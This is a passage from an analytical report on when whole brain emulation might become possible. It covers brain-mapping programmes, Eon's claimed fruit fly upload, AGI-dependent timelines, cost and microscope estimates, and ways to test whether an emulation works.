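The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the main public programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, which it launched in 2023. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. A thirtieth is about 15 cubic millimetres, many times more than anyone has yet mapped in a mammal. Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* (2023) describes the work as groundwork for mapping entire brains.

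The programme has been cautious from the beginning. John Ngai, who directs the NIH's brain research initiative, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that even with funding, scientists would need at least five years before they could start building the map. Google is also mapping a small part of the mouse brain, and Google Research compares the effort to the early Human Genome Project, when scientists spent years on a small part of the genome while they improved their methods.

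E11 has a much faster schedule. Payne planned to increase the volume imaged about tenfold every year. Five tenfold increases from 0.01 cubic millimetres give 1,000, which is more than a whole mouse brain, so the plan's arithmetic at least works. On this schedule, E11 would image about 1 cubic millimetre by the end of 2026. But the preprint that Payne promised for early 2025 appeared in late September and still described a volume of 0.01 cubic millimetres.

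Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has set the earliest target date for a working model of a mammal. As of March 2026, it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, an article from The Verge copied on Techyes, calls this timeline "to put it generously, ambitious".

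Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross also expects "mind migration" to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). The digest looks machine-generated and misspells the company's name, so the figure may be inaccurate. According to the digest, Eon was also raising money for the mouse project at the time, which gave the company a reason to sound confident.

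Eon's date for the mouse is hard to reconcile with the mapping schedules. In March 2028, two years from March 2026, the NIH programme hopes to have scanned a thirtieth of a mouse brain, and E11 would still have more than a year to go. Eon would have to finish its emulation before either project expects to have a complete map. It could fill the gaps with statistical guesses, as the Blue Brain Project did, but the emulation would then lack the accurate connectome that Zanichelli and colleagues require. Outsiders would also need a way to check the result. When Eon announced its fly, it had published the code for the brain model, which came from earlier research, but not for the new part that connected the brain to a body.

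### From a map to a working model

Even if E11 is right and a complete mouse map exists by 2030, researchers still could not record most of the neurons in a living mouse brain, and they would have no proven way to predict the missing activity from the map.

A project on larval zebrafish shows how much work it takes to get both an activity recording and a wiring map from one animal. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in a single fish while it performed tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, this took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026, which would let researchers test how well the wiring predicts the activity. Doing the same in a mouse would be harder, because a mouse has a thousand times as many neurons as the team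 recorded, and most of them are too deep for a microscope to reach.

The new tools do help with modelling, because researchers can see which proteins a synapse contains by expanding the tissue. But PRISM needed 12 rounds of imaging for 23 proteins, or about two per round. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. At PRISM's rate, that would take at least a hundred rounds on the same piece of tissue, and imaging would cost correspondingly more.

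If brain maps become cheap before anyone knows how to turn them into working models, there could be little warning. Laboratories might already hold many complete mouse maps, and eventually a human one, when somebody works out the missing rules. Sandberg described this kind of sudden breakthrough for the case where neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. For humans, however, someone would first have to make the map, and a project that costs $50 billion for the imaging alone would be difficult to keep secret.

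## The view that advanced AI will set the date

The forecasts so far assume that people will do most of the research. If AGI arrives first, it could do much of that research itself, and the date of the first emulated person would depend mainly on the date of AGI. The 2026 LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts that human emulation is decades away without AGI, but that AGI will arrive within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. After that, the first human emulation might take only another year or so.

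The author discloses using the AI model Claude extensively for both the writing and the rough calculations. That is a reason to check the numbers, some of which do need checking, but not to dismiss the memo.

### What AI would speed up

AI could do any work that is done on a computer. It would trace neurons through the images and correct its own mistakes, which would remove most of the current cost of mapping a brain. It could also choose better experiments and write faster simulation software. The memo's author assumes that AI would do these jobs in almost no time.

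Laboratory work would still be slow. Fixing, expanding and staining the tissue takes several weeks no matter how many machines are available. Researchers would also have to grow neurons in dishes to learn the update rules, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. The author's timetable after AGI looks like this:

| Stage | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3–12 months | Growing two to four batches of neurons |
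| Testing on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning at least one mouse brain and comparing its emulation with real behaviour |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |
| Total, if no stages overlap | 7–20 months | |

The memo's most optimistic total is roughly six months, so its author must expect some overlap. Finishing that quickly would also require simulations to replace most experiments, everything to work the first time, and about $10 billion in spending on equipment. The author thinks it could easily take more than 12 months, and the memo's summary is more cautious, giving "several years".

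The mouse stage looks too short. It allows for one or two rounds of correction, although the author admits there could be more. The zebrafish project that Schons describes took hundreds of attempts to record and scan a single fish. If each failed attempt with a mouse took two months, ten failures would add almost two years. A rich laboratory could run several attempts at once, and an AI might make fewer mistakes, but some tests can't be hurried. An emulated mouse might behave normally for a day and go wrong after a month, and to find out, researchers would have to compare it with living mice for the whole month.

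The timetable also assumes superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, although its heading is "If AGI arrives tomorrow". If superintelligence came several years after AGI, those years would add to the delay.

### Sixteen thousand microscopes

By the memo's estimate, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 light microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. A three-month scan, as in the timetable, would take about 64,000 microscopes. The calculation has three steps:

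1. LICONN, a recent form of expansion microscopy, imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours, as Zanichelli and colleagues also report. One microscope working without a break would therefore image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year.
2. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it would take about 900,000 microscope-years.
3. A faster microscope called ExA-SPIM can record 56 times as many voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. Dividing 900,000 by 56 gives about 16,000.

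The first two steps are sound. The third combines LICONN's sharpness with ExA-SPIM's speed. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* reports that ExA-SPIM can distinguish points 375 nanometres apart across the image and 750 in depth, in tissue expanded fourfold. LICONN's figures are about 20 and 50 nanometres. Matching them with ExA-SPIM's optics would require expanding the tissue 60- to 75-fold, but the best current methods reach about 24-fold. So the estimate depends on a microscope that nobody has built. The memo's author acknowledges that ExA-SPIM isn't sharp enough, and Zanichelli and colleagues agree that faster optics are the way to scale LICONN up.

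LICONN would also have to scale up a long way to map a human brain. The largest pieces of brain in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, the paper that introduced the method, measured about a million cubic microns, less than a billionth of a human brain.

A different experiment suggests that the memo's figure of 16,000 is nevertheless a reasonable guess. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes, in its journal version, a team that imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that handles smell, in 10 days. After imaging each layer, the team dissolved it with ultraviolet light to reach the next. They had expanded the tissue only twofold, which was enough to follow axons but not to reconstruct some of the synapses and dendrites (the branches that receive signals).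 Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough. If the team used a single microscope, then at their imaging speed a human brain expanded 4.5-fold would take about 12,000 microscope-years. This is also an extrapolation, but it starts from a different instrument.

The memo's estimate for electron microscopes is less reliable. It gives 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain, while Collins and colleagues calculate between 333,000 and 3.6 million, depending on the instrument. The memo's figure comes from a sentence that describes 20 electron microscopes scanning an entire mouse brain in four years as if this had happened, though nobody has done it.

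Collins and colleagues also point out practical problems besides the number of microscopes needed. Expanded gels can tear or stretch unevenly. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up and could lose information at every cut.

The timetable's figure of $10 billion looks roughly right. At the memo's price of $175,000 to $250,000 for an ExA-SPIM system, 64,000 microscopes would cost $11 billion to $16 billion. But if the tissue needed several rounds of staining, the imaging time or the number of microscopes would rise in proportion.

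### Why the savings may not add up

Schons took AI into account when he gave his late-2040s date, and his objection that dozens of steps have to happen in order applies here too, because the steps AI doesn't speed up limit how fast the whole project can go. If AI makes the work that takes up a share p of the total time s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, if planning and computing take up three quarters of the time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project is only four times as fast, and 20 years become five. To cut Schons's 20 years or so to one, AI would have to eliminate 95% of the time.

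The memo quotes Schons's argument and "basically" agrees with it, so their positions are closer than their dates suggest. Schons allows for the years people need to learn laboratory skills by hand, and expects expensive equipment and ethical limits on the use of human tissue to slow the work further. The memo assumes that the money is available from the start, that AI already has the necessary skills, and that thousands of machines can do the physical work in parallel. Under those assumptions, most of the 20 years could disappear.

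The remaining work is trial and error in the laboratory, and nobody knows how many rounds it would take. The author's estimate of "more than 12 months" is therefore more plausible than six months, and a five-year delay after AGI would not be surprising.

### When AGI might arrive

If the date of emulation depends on when AGI arrives, it is as uncertain as the date of AGI. A 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, found that AGI forecasts differ by decades. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Some forecasters, including leaders of major AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly point to the 2030s. The median estimate in the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, was 2047.

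The forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across many fields. The survey asked when machines would outperform people at every task, which is harder to achieve. It also asked when all labour would be automated, which would require employers to adopt the machines as well. The median answer to that question was 2116.

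The last column below adds one to five years to each forecast, to cover both the memo's "more than 12 months" and its "several years".

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date | Human emulation possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI laboratory leaders, 2026 | AGI | 2027–2030 | 2028–2035 |
| The memo's author, 2026 | AGI | probably 2031–2036 | 2032–2041 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 | 2048–2052 |

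If AGI arrives in 2047, it would hardly bring emulation earlier than Schons's optimistic date, which he reached without assuming AGI. But it would come more than 70 years before the neuroscientists' median of 2125. The 2047 figure may be out of date, since the survey is three years old and its median was already moving earlier.

### A late date with little warning

The first emulated person could arrive through ordinary research or through AGI, whichever is faster. The arrival date is therefore T = min(T_research, T_AGI + d), where d is the delay between AGI and the first emulated person. A forecaster can thus give a late median date and still expect very little warning if emulation comes early.

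Suppose someone expects ordinary research to produce the first emulated person in 2090. They also give a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by 2040, with emulation two years later, and a 60% chance that it won't arrive this century. Their median date is 2090, despite the 40% chance of an emulated person by 2042. If AGI did arrive, it would give about two years' warning, provided people recognised it as the sign. If they waited for a working mouse emulation, they would have only the time it takes to scan a human brain, which is two to four months in the memo's timetable. Sandberg, by contrast, expected emulated animals to give years of notice if computing power was the last requirement to be met.

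However, emulation might not happen until long after it becomes possible. By the memo's calculations, an hour of work from an emulated person would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. AGI would probably be cheaper than either. Businesses would have little reason to pay for emulations, so demand would have to come from people who want a particular person, such as a relative who has died or a copy of themselves. There may be few such customers, since the equipment for a fast scan would cost about $10 billion.

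### How many emulations could run

The first emulated people would also be expensive to keep running. The memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) or their equivalent. Memory is the limit, because storing the current state of every synapse takes 3 to 5 petabytes and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes.

Dividing one by the other gives 37,500 to 62,500 chips, so only the top of the author's range follows from these figures. To run on 20,000 chips, the memo's central estimate, the program would have to store less, for example by leaving out some synapses. The author admits that the possible savings from this are "not well-grounded". Schons's estimate is also about 20,000 chips, but for much simpler neurons.

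At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The laboratory in this report's opening scene would save about $2.4 million by switching the woman off from Friday evening to Monday morning.

The emulations would not think thousands of times faster than people either. The model updates every neuron 10,000 times per second of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one update before any of them begins the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each update, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculations alone take. The memo's author therefore expects a maximum of about five times human speed.

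The memo uses a published projection that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. If 1% of them were used for emulations, about 20 could run in 2026 and 50 in 2027. If the supply then doubled every year, the same 1% could run nearly 13,000 emulated people by 2035.

This growth is the basis of an older argument for wanting emulation early. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. A country with 50 emulated people has time to correct its mistakes. They also thought, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them would be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

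If AGI comes first, neither condition is likely to hold. Chips would be plentiful, and on this timetable researchers would work out how neurons learn before anyone scans a human. But a few thousand expensive emulated people might change little compared with AGI. Eckersley and Sandberg also expect emulation to be comparatively safe if computer security is good enough for owners to protect their processing time, and destabilising if thieves can easily take it.

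### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Trying to develop emulation early could backfire if the research also helped to build AGI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it would. Long before researchers could emulate a whole brain, they would have accurate models of some aspects of it, such as how neurons learn. AI companies could use those models to make their own systems more powerful. The research would therefore add to the risks from AI for years, and would bring benefits only if somebody completed an emulation. One commenter mostly agrees but considers mapping the wiring of whole brains beneficial.

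The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The research would not speed up emulation much either, since AGI would soon replace most of what people had discovered. Even $3 billion of research over 20 years would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by only about three months.

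The memo's estimate of the speedup stays small even with a breakthrough included. Its author considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience gives AI an insight worth five years of progress, and calls that generous. Even on the memo's highest figures, the $100 million would bring AGI forward by only about four days for each year until it arrives.

But the calculation treats emulation research as an ordinary share of neuroscience. According to the LessWrong post, it is riskier than other neuroscience because emulating a whole brain first requires a long series of partial models that ordinary neuroscience is unlikely to produce soon. The memo's figure therefore doesn't settle the dispute. The commenter's exception is reasonable, because models of how neurons learn would probably be more useful to AI companies than wiring maps.

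### Other machine minds first

An emulated person may not be the first machine that people seriously believe to be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only digital minds that could benefit or be harmed roughly as much as a typical human.

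Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely to be conscious in principle, with a median of 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning systems such as language models. But they expected machine learning to get there first, because that is where the money goes:

| First digital mind | Median probability |
|---|---|
| A machine learning system | 50% |
| A brain simulation | 15% |
| Another kind of computer system | 10% |
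| None will ever exist | 20% |

Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 20% chance of a digital mind by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. For 2040, the AI researchers and the specialists in digital minds both gave medians of about 50%, while the forecasters, of whom there were only seven, gave 15%.

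Participants then forecast what would follow if the first digital mind were a machine learning system created by 2040. The median participant expected that within five years, digital minds would together be capable of as much welfare as a billion people. Most expected a sizeable number of these systems to claim to be conscious or ask for legal protection. They also expected the public to disagree about whether the claims were true, and to support basic protection from harm more readily than full civil rights.

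If they are right, lawmakers and courts will settle on some rules with chatbots in mind, before any emulated person exists. A court might, for example, disregard a program's statements about its own feelings, because language models learn to produce such statements from human writing. The same rule would apply to the woman in the opening scene, even though her program would have come from a scan of her brain.

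A ban could affect her more directly. Participants leaned slightly towards thinking that a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good. Caviola and Saad's definition of digital minds includes conscious brain simulations, so a law that used it could forbid the laboratory from starting her program.

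## What must be copied, and how anyone would know that it worked

Much of the disagreement about dates comes from disagreement about what an emulation has to include. If a wiring map and simple digital neurons are enough, the date depends on when somebody can afford to map a human brain. If researchers must also measure the chemistry of each synapse and learn how it changes with experience, they would still have a long research programme ahead of them after finishing the map. Michael Andregg, the optimistic chief executive of Eon Systems, calls scanning a human brain "a known engineering problem" in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), but says that modelling the neurons is the biggest uncertainty.

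### The dispute over detail

Besides the update rules, a wiring map leaves out several things that might matter:

- Receptors are the proteins on the receiving side of a synapse. They determine whether a chemical excites or quiets the cell, and how quickly.
- Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how whole groups of neurons respond.
- Gap junctions connect two cells electrically, and most maps record them poorly.
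- Glia are the brain's other cells, which are not neurons but may affect how neurons behave.

Zanichelli and colleagues say only experiments can show which of these an emulation needs. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for brain mapping at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have not agreed on what "good enough" means.

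Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to settle the dispute in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both structure and activity, because nobody can measure both across a whole human brain. A preserved brain doesn't change, so technicians can cut it up, share the pieces among hundreds of microscopes and take ten years to map it. But a spike lasts about a millisecond, and to record a whole brain at work, a laboratory would have to catch every spike as it happened, deep inside living tissue, without harming the person.

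### The worm

There is still no convincing emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which should be the easiest case because it has only 300 neurons and has had a wiring diagram since 1986. The recordings that cover about half its neurons last only around 16 minutes per animal.

Two projects have come closest to emulating a worm. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls, but its simulated brain gets no information back from its body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes that feedback, and its worm zigzags towards a target. The BAAIWorm model has 136 neurons, and its developers adjusted the synapses until its activity resembled recordings from real worms. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the worm's whole nervous system.

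Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on worm emulation at MIT, concludes that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues supports him. They activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 such chemicals, called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation includes them yet.

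The other reading is that nobody has collected the data. The tools for switching worm neurons on and off with light date only from 2005, and biologists have measured the electrical properties of just a few cells. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed working out how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. They have published no funding plan. Recordings of undisturbed worms are a poor substitute. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead, but they would need roughly 8,400 worms to reach two minutes.

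These readings are compatible, since everyone agrees that the 1986 diagram was not enough. People still disagree about how much is missing, and the worm may be a misleading guide for other brains. Few of its neurons fire spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, so a spiking brain might be easier to emulate from a wiring map. Individual worms also differ in up to 40 or 50% of their synaptic connections yet behave much alike, which suggests that a generic emulation could get many synapses wrong and still work. This is less reassuring for an emulation of a particular person, because nobody knows which differences make one animal unlike another.

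### What the fly's wiring predicts

Models built from wiring have a better record in the fruit fly. FlyWire, a map of an adult female's brain completed in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu's model of it has 127,400 neurons, according to *Mechanistic bridges*. That is about 91% of the finished map, just above the 90% minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "whole brain" model in September 2025.

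Every neuron in Shiu's model obeys the same two equations:

τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g  and  τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from its synapses. The input fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. A spike from another neuron raises g by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between them, or lowers it by the same amount for each inhibitory one. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to deliver a spike at the same time to make a resting neuron fire.

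The 0.275 was the model's only free parameter. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shiu's team chose it so that sugar would activate the neuron that extends the proboscis. The model's response to sugar was therefore partly built in. Its predictions about which other neurons drive feeding and grooming are better evidence, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of them.

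Minnick and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They used a newer map of both the brain and the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) and kept all of Shiu's values. They chose 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and wrote down the pass criteria before running the model. Seven pathways passed, four failed, and the other four worked only partly or only after the team added something.

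The fly's escape response is an example of what a map can miss. When something looms at a fly, neurons in its visual system activate a large cell called the giant fibre, which makes the fly jump. In the model, the giant fibre fired about 45 times a second, but the neuron for the jumping muscle didn't fire. In a real fly, a gap junction carries that signal, but the map leaves it out because it records only chemical synapses. Once the team added a connection by hand, the pathway worked.

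The model also got smell badly wrong. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons in the fly's learning centre that represent smells. In the model, each of two test odours activated 68% of them, and the cells that responded most strongly were nearly the same for both. The team could bring this into the natural range only by cutting one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. So far, models built from a wiring map and simple neurons seem to reproduce many short reflexes, but they do much worse when the result depends on chemistry missing from the map.

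### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In early March 2026, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted the video of the virtual fly on X. The fly heads across sand towards slices of banana while a digital brain flickers beside it. A couple of days later Andregg wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." He also called it "a real uploaded animal" and said the company took seriously the possibility that the fly had experiences. Millions of people saw the posts.

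Eon published a technical account on 10 March. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the system repeats four steps:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as a taste of sugar or dust on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few output neurons that the team picked by hand. One type sets the forward speed, two others steer, and others start grooming or feeding.
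4. A virtual body called NeuroMechFly carries out the command for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

According to Preserving Hope's newsletter article *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body, and about 15,000 in its nerve cord that turn those commands into leg movements. Eon's model had no nerve cord. It used walking controllers already trained to imitate real flies, so the brain model only had to send commands to go forward or turn.

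Eon acknowledged in its account that the team had chosen some of the links between brain and body more or less arbitrarily, and that the fly had no hormones and could not learn. It called the fly's visual activity "somewhat decorative" because that activity had little effect on behaviour. Eon also said that the demonstration did not prove that structure alone could produce everything a fly does.

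Few people who saw the video will have read that. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's writer agreed that the word "upload" was "overhype", but thought the experiment worth celebrating anyway. In his defence, Andregg told The Verge that uploading is not "a binary concept" and has different levels. Preserving Hope replied that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as was any other model that used some anatomical data.

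Andregg is right that accuracy comes in degrees, and Zanichelli and colleagues also grade models on several scales. But someone who claims a partial success should say which part succeeded. "We've uploaded a fruit fly" leaves this out, and most readers would take it to mean that the fly in the computer could do what the original did.

### Would a simple script do as well?

Preserving Hope suggests a test in which three rules replace the whole brain model: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. If the video would look much the same, it is not evidence that the brain model works. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with built-in balance and gait could turn even random signals into something that looks like a fly walking.

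Neither critic reports having made the substitution, but they are very probably right about the video, because Eon's brain model could only select from a few actions that the body could already perform.

In October, Minnick and colleagues published measurements that come close to the proposed test. They put their own model in the same virtual body and let 20 simulated flies look for 32 sources of odour in nine arenas. They also tried several replacements for the intact brain:

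| What controlled the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| The measured wiring | 95% |
| The same neurons with shuffled connections | 18% |
| The measured wiring without the learning centre | 11% |
| A random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Leg commands replayed from an earlier run, with the senses off | 2% |

The wiring clearly made a difference, which Eon's video could not show. But the brain supplied only a single number, for how attractive the odour was. A rule that the team wrote by hand compared the odour on the fly's left and right, worked out which way to turn, and multiplied the turn by that number. When the team removed the learning centre, with its thousands of neurons, and fixed the number at 1.44, the fly again found every source in the test arena. Minnick and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't show that the connectome works out the turn.

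The flies that found 95% of the sources had roughly ten times too many Kenyon cells active while they did it. A model can therefore do very well at a task while its internal activity is badly wrong.

Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring isn't always a fair test either. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that modellers often adjust the unmeasured properties of neurons until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled version. In one of Liu's models of the fly's learning centre, the real wiring scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled one on a memory test, even when Liu tuned each separately. When Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from living flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower. When the mix of active cells matched what brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all, so something else in it must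 be wrong.

Some of Liu's other results held up under every method. For example, the fly's internal compass works only with its real layout. But the warning applies to the 95% and 18% above. Shuffling left the learning centre almost silent, perhaps partly because Shiu's team had set the synapse strength using real fly wiring and nobody had adjusted it for the shuffled network.

The fly's wiring can do things that no fly does if researchers train every connection. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports that a network with the fly's connections learned to add numbers such as 38 and 45.

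### Learning needs rules that a map doesn't show

A model with fixed synapses can't form lasting memories, because an event affects it only while the resulting activity keeps circulating. Minnick and colleagues therefore gave their simulated fly one rule for changing its synapses. In living flies, a synapse from a Kenyon cell weakens if dopamine arrives when the cell has recently been active. The team copied this by weakening the synapses from recently active Kenyon cells whenever it sent a punishment signal. All 20 simulated flies went to the source of an odour before training, but none did after six episodes that paired the odour with the punishment signal.

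Flies that received the punishment without the odour also avoided the odour afterwards, so whatever they had learned, it was not that the odour predicted punishment. This happened because most Kenyon cells, which encode smells, were firing whether or not there was an odour. When the one class of synapse was cut to 15% strength, only the flies that had experienced odour and punishment together learned to avoid the odour.

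The model also needed a learning rate, which sets how much each punishment weakens a synapse. At a rate of 0.00001, all 20 trained flies still approached the odour, but at three times that rate none did. Over an 800-fold range of higher rates, the brain's rating of the odour hardly changed. An emulation might therefore tolerate large errors in some values but fail because of a small error in another, and a wiring map doesn't show which values must be accurate.

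This was one rule for one type of synapse, and fly biologists had already worked out how it behaves. The human brain has many types of synapse, and nobody knows the slow rules for most of them. Researchers have to discover these rules through experiments on living tissue, so the date of the first emulation is much harder to predict than the cost of a map.

### What would count as success

One test is to predict brain activity that the model has not seen. The most thorough attempt is ZAPBench, a public benchmark built on the zebrafish larva whose brain Harvard, Google and Janelia are also mapping. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, recorded 71,721 of its neurons for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene. A model sees either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and has to predict the next 30 seconds. Its score is the average error across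 all N neurons:

error = (1/N) × Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

The team kept one of the nine scenes out of training altogether, to see how models would cope with something new.

Most of the models usually did better than simple guesses. One such guess was each neuron's average response to the same scene. With four seconds of activity to work from, only 53 of 120 runs beat that guess at the end of the 30-second forecast. Models that forecast each neuron separately did about as well as most of those that combined information from many neurons, so the forecasts made little use of how the neurons affect each other. Errors were often larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps fish form memories.

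Since then, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) has described a Google program that writes models for ZAPBench. One model adjusts each neuron's properties according to its recent activity and learns a substitute for the missing wiring. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* reports testing its model on a fish not used in training.

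ZAPBench alone can't show that an emulation works. Researchers can test any kind of model on it, including one that predicts well for reasons unrelated to how the fish's brain works. The recording captures about one image a second, which is too slow to detect single spikes. Brains are also partly random, so even a perfect model would make some errors, and Lueckmann and colleagues don't know how many. But adding the same fish's wiring map, once finished, would allow one of the first direct tests in a vertebrate of how much of the brain's activity its wiring explains.

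A convincing emulation would have to pass other tests too. Silencing a neuron should have the same effects in the model as in the animal. The model should also learn from experience and cope with situations its builders didn't plan for. The Carboncopies Foundation would also check whether a digital fly's internal compass works like a real fly's, and whether the digital fly has the memories of a particular fly. A laboratory could test memory by training a living fly to avoid an odour, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation avoids that odour without being trained.

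The prospects for running these tests on people are uneven:

| Test | In a small animal | In a human |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting unseen activity | Possible for most of a larval fish's brain | About 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes, in surgical patients |
| Responding correctly to interventions | Switch chosen neurons on or off with light | Compare the effects of drugs, or of electrical stimulation during surgery |
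| Learning | Train the animal and the model on the same task | Easy: teach it something and ask again next week |
| Coping with new situations | Needs a realistic body and surroundings | Easy, through conversation |
| Keeping one individual's memories | Train, scan, then test the model | Ask about private events that no record mentions |

The easy tests of a human emulation, such as holding a conversation or remembering last week's lesson, would not prove that the program works like a brain, because a chatbot might pass them too. For the same reason, walking did not prove it for Eon's fly. Recordings of individual neurons would be much better evidence, but nobody can make enough of them in a person, so the main evidence about the program's internal workings would have to come from animals. If a laboratory had recorded several mice, scanned them, and shown that their emulations matched the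 recordings, it would have some reason to trust the same method on a human brain.

For the woman in the opening scene, private memories would be the best test. Before her death, she could write down several hundred facts that appear in no letter, photograph or message, such as what was in the drawer beside her childhood bed. Someone independent would keep the list from the engineers. A chatbot trained on her letters could only guess at them. If the program got most of them right, and nobody had leaked the list, that would be strong evidence that its memories came from her brain. It would not show that the program learns or feels as she did, or that it feels anything. A generic emulation could not take this test, because it has no earlier life to remember.

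### A claim that comes before the evidence

Checking the fly claim was fairly quick, partly because the brain model, the body and the map all came from earlier published work, and partly because fly specialists knew which signals to ask about. Preserving Hope published its reply within about two weeks, but by then millions of people had seen the claim.

A claim to have emulated a person would take much longer to check than a claim about a fly. A company that said it had emulated a dead woman might refuse to release the scan, citing trade secrets or her privacy, and few outsiders would have the equipment to run the program. A video of the emulation greeting her daughter by name would convince far more people than a video of an emulated fly eating a banana, although a chatbot with a synthetic voice could produce the same scene. Relatives, journalists and possibly a judge would have to respond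 while specialists were still asking for data.

Agreeing on the tests in advance would help. Minnick and colleagues set their pass marks before running the model, and then reported that one steering neuron had missed its mark by 0.004 spikes per second. Eon says it is drafting a framework for grading the accuracy of emulations, and Carboncopies is developing a public challenge for the same purpose. But the memory test has to begin while the person is alive, because if the woman never wrote her list, the laboratory can't make one after the video has come out.

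## The case for early philosophical and legal work, and the case for waiting

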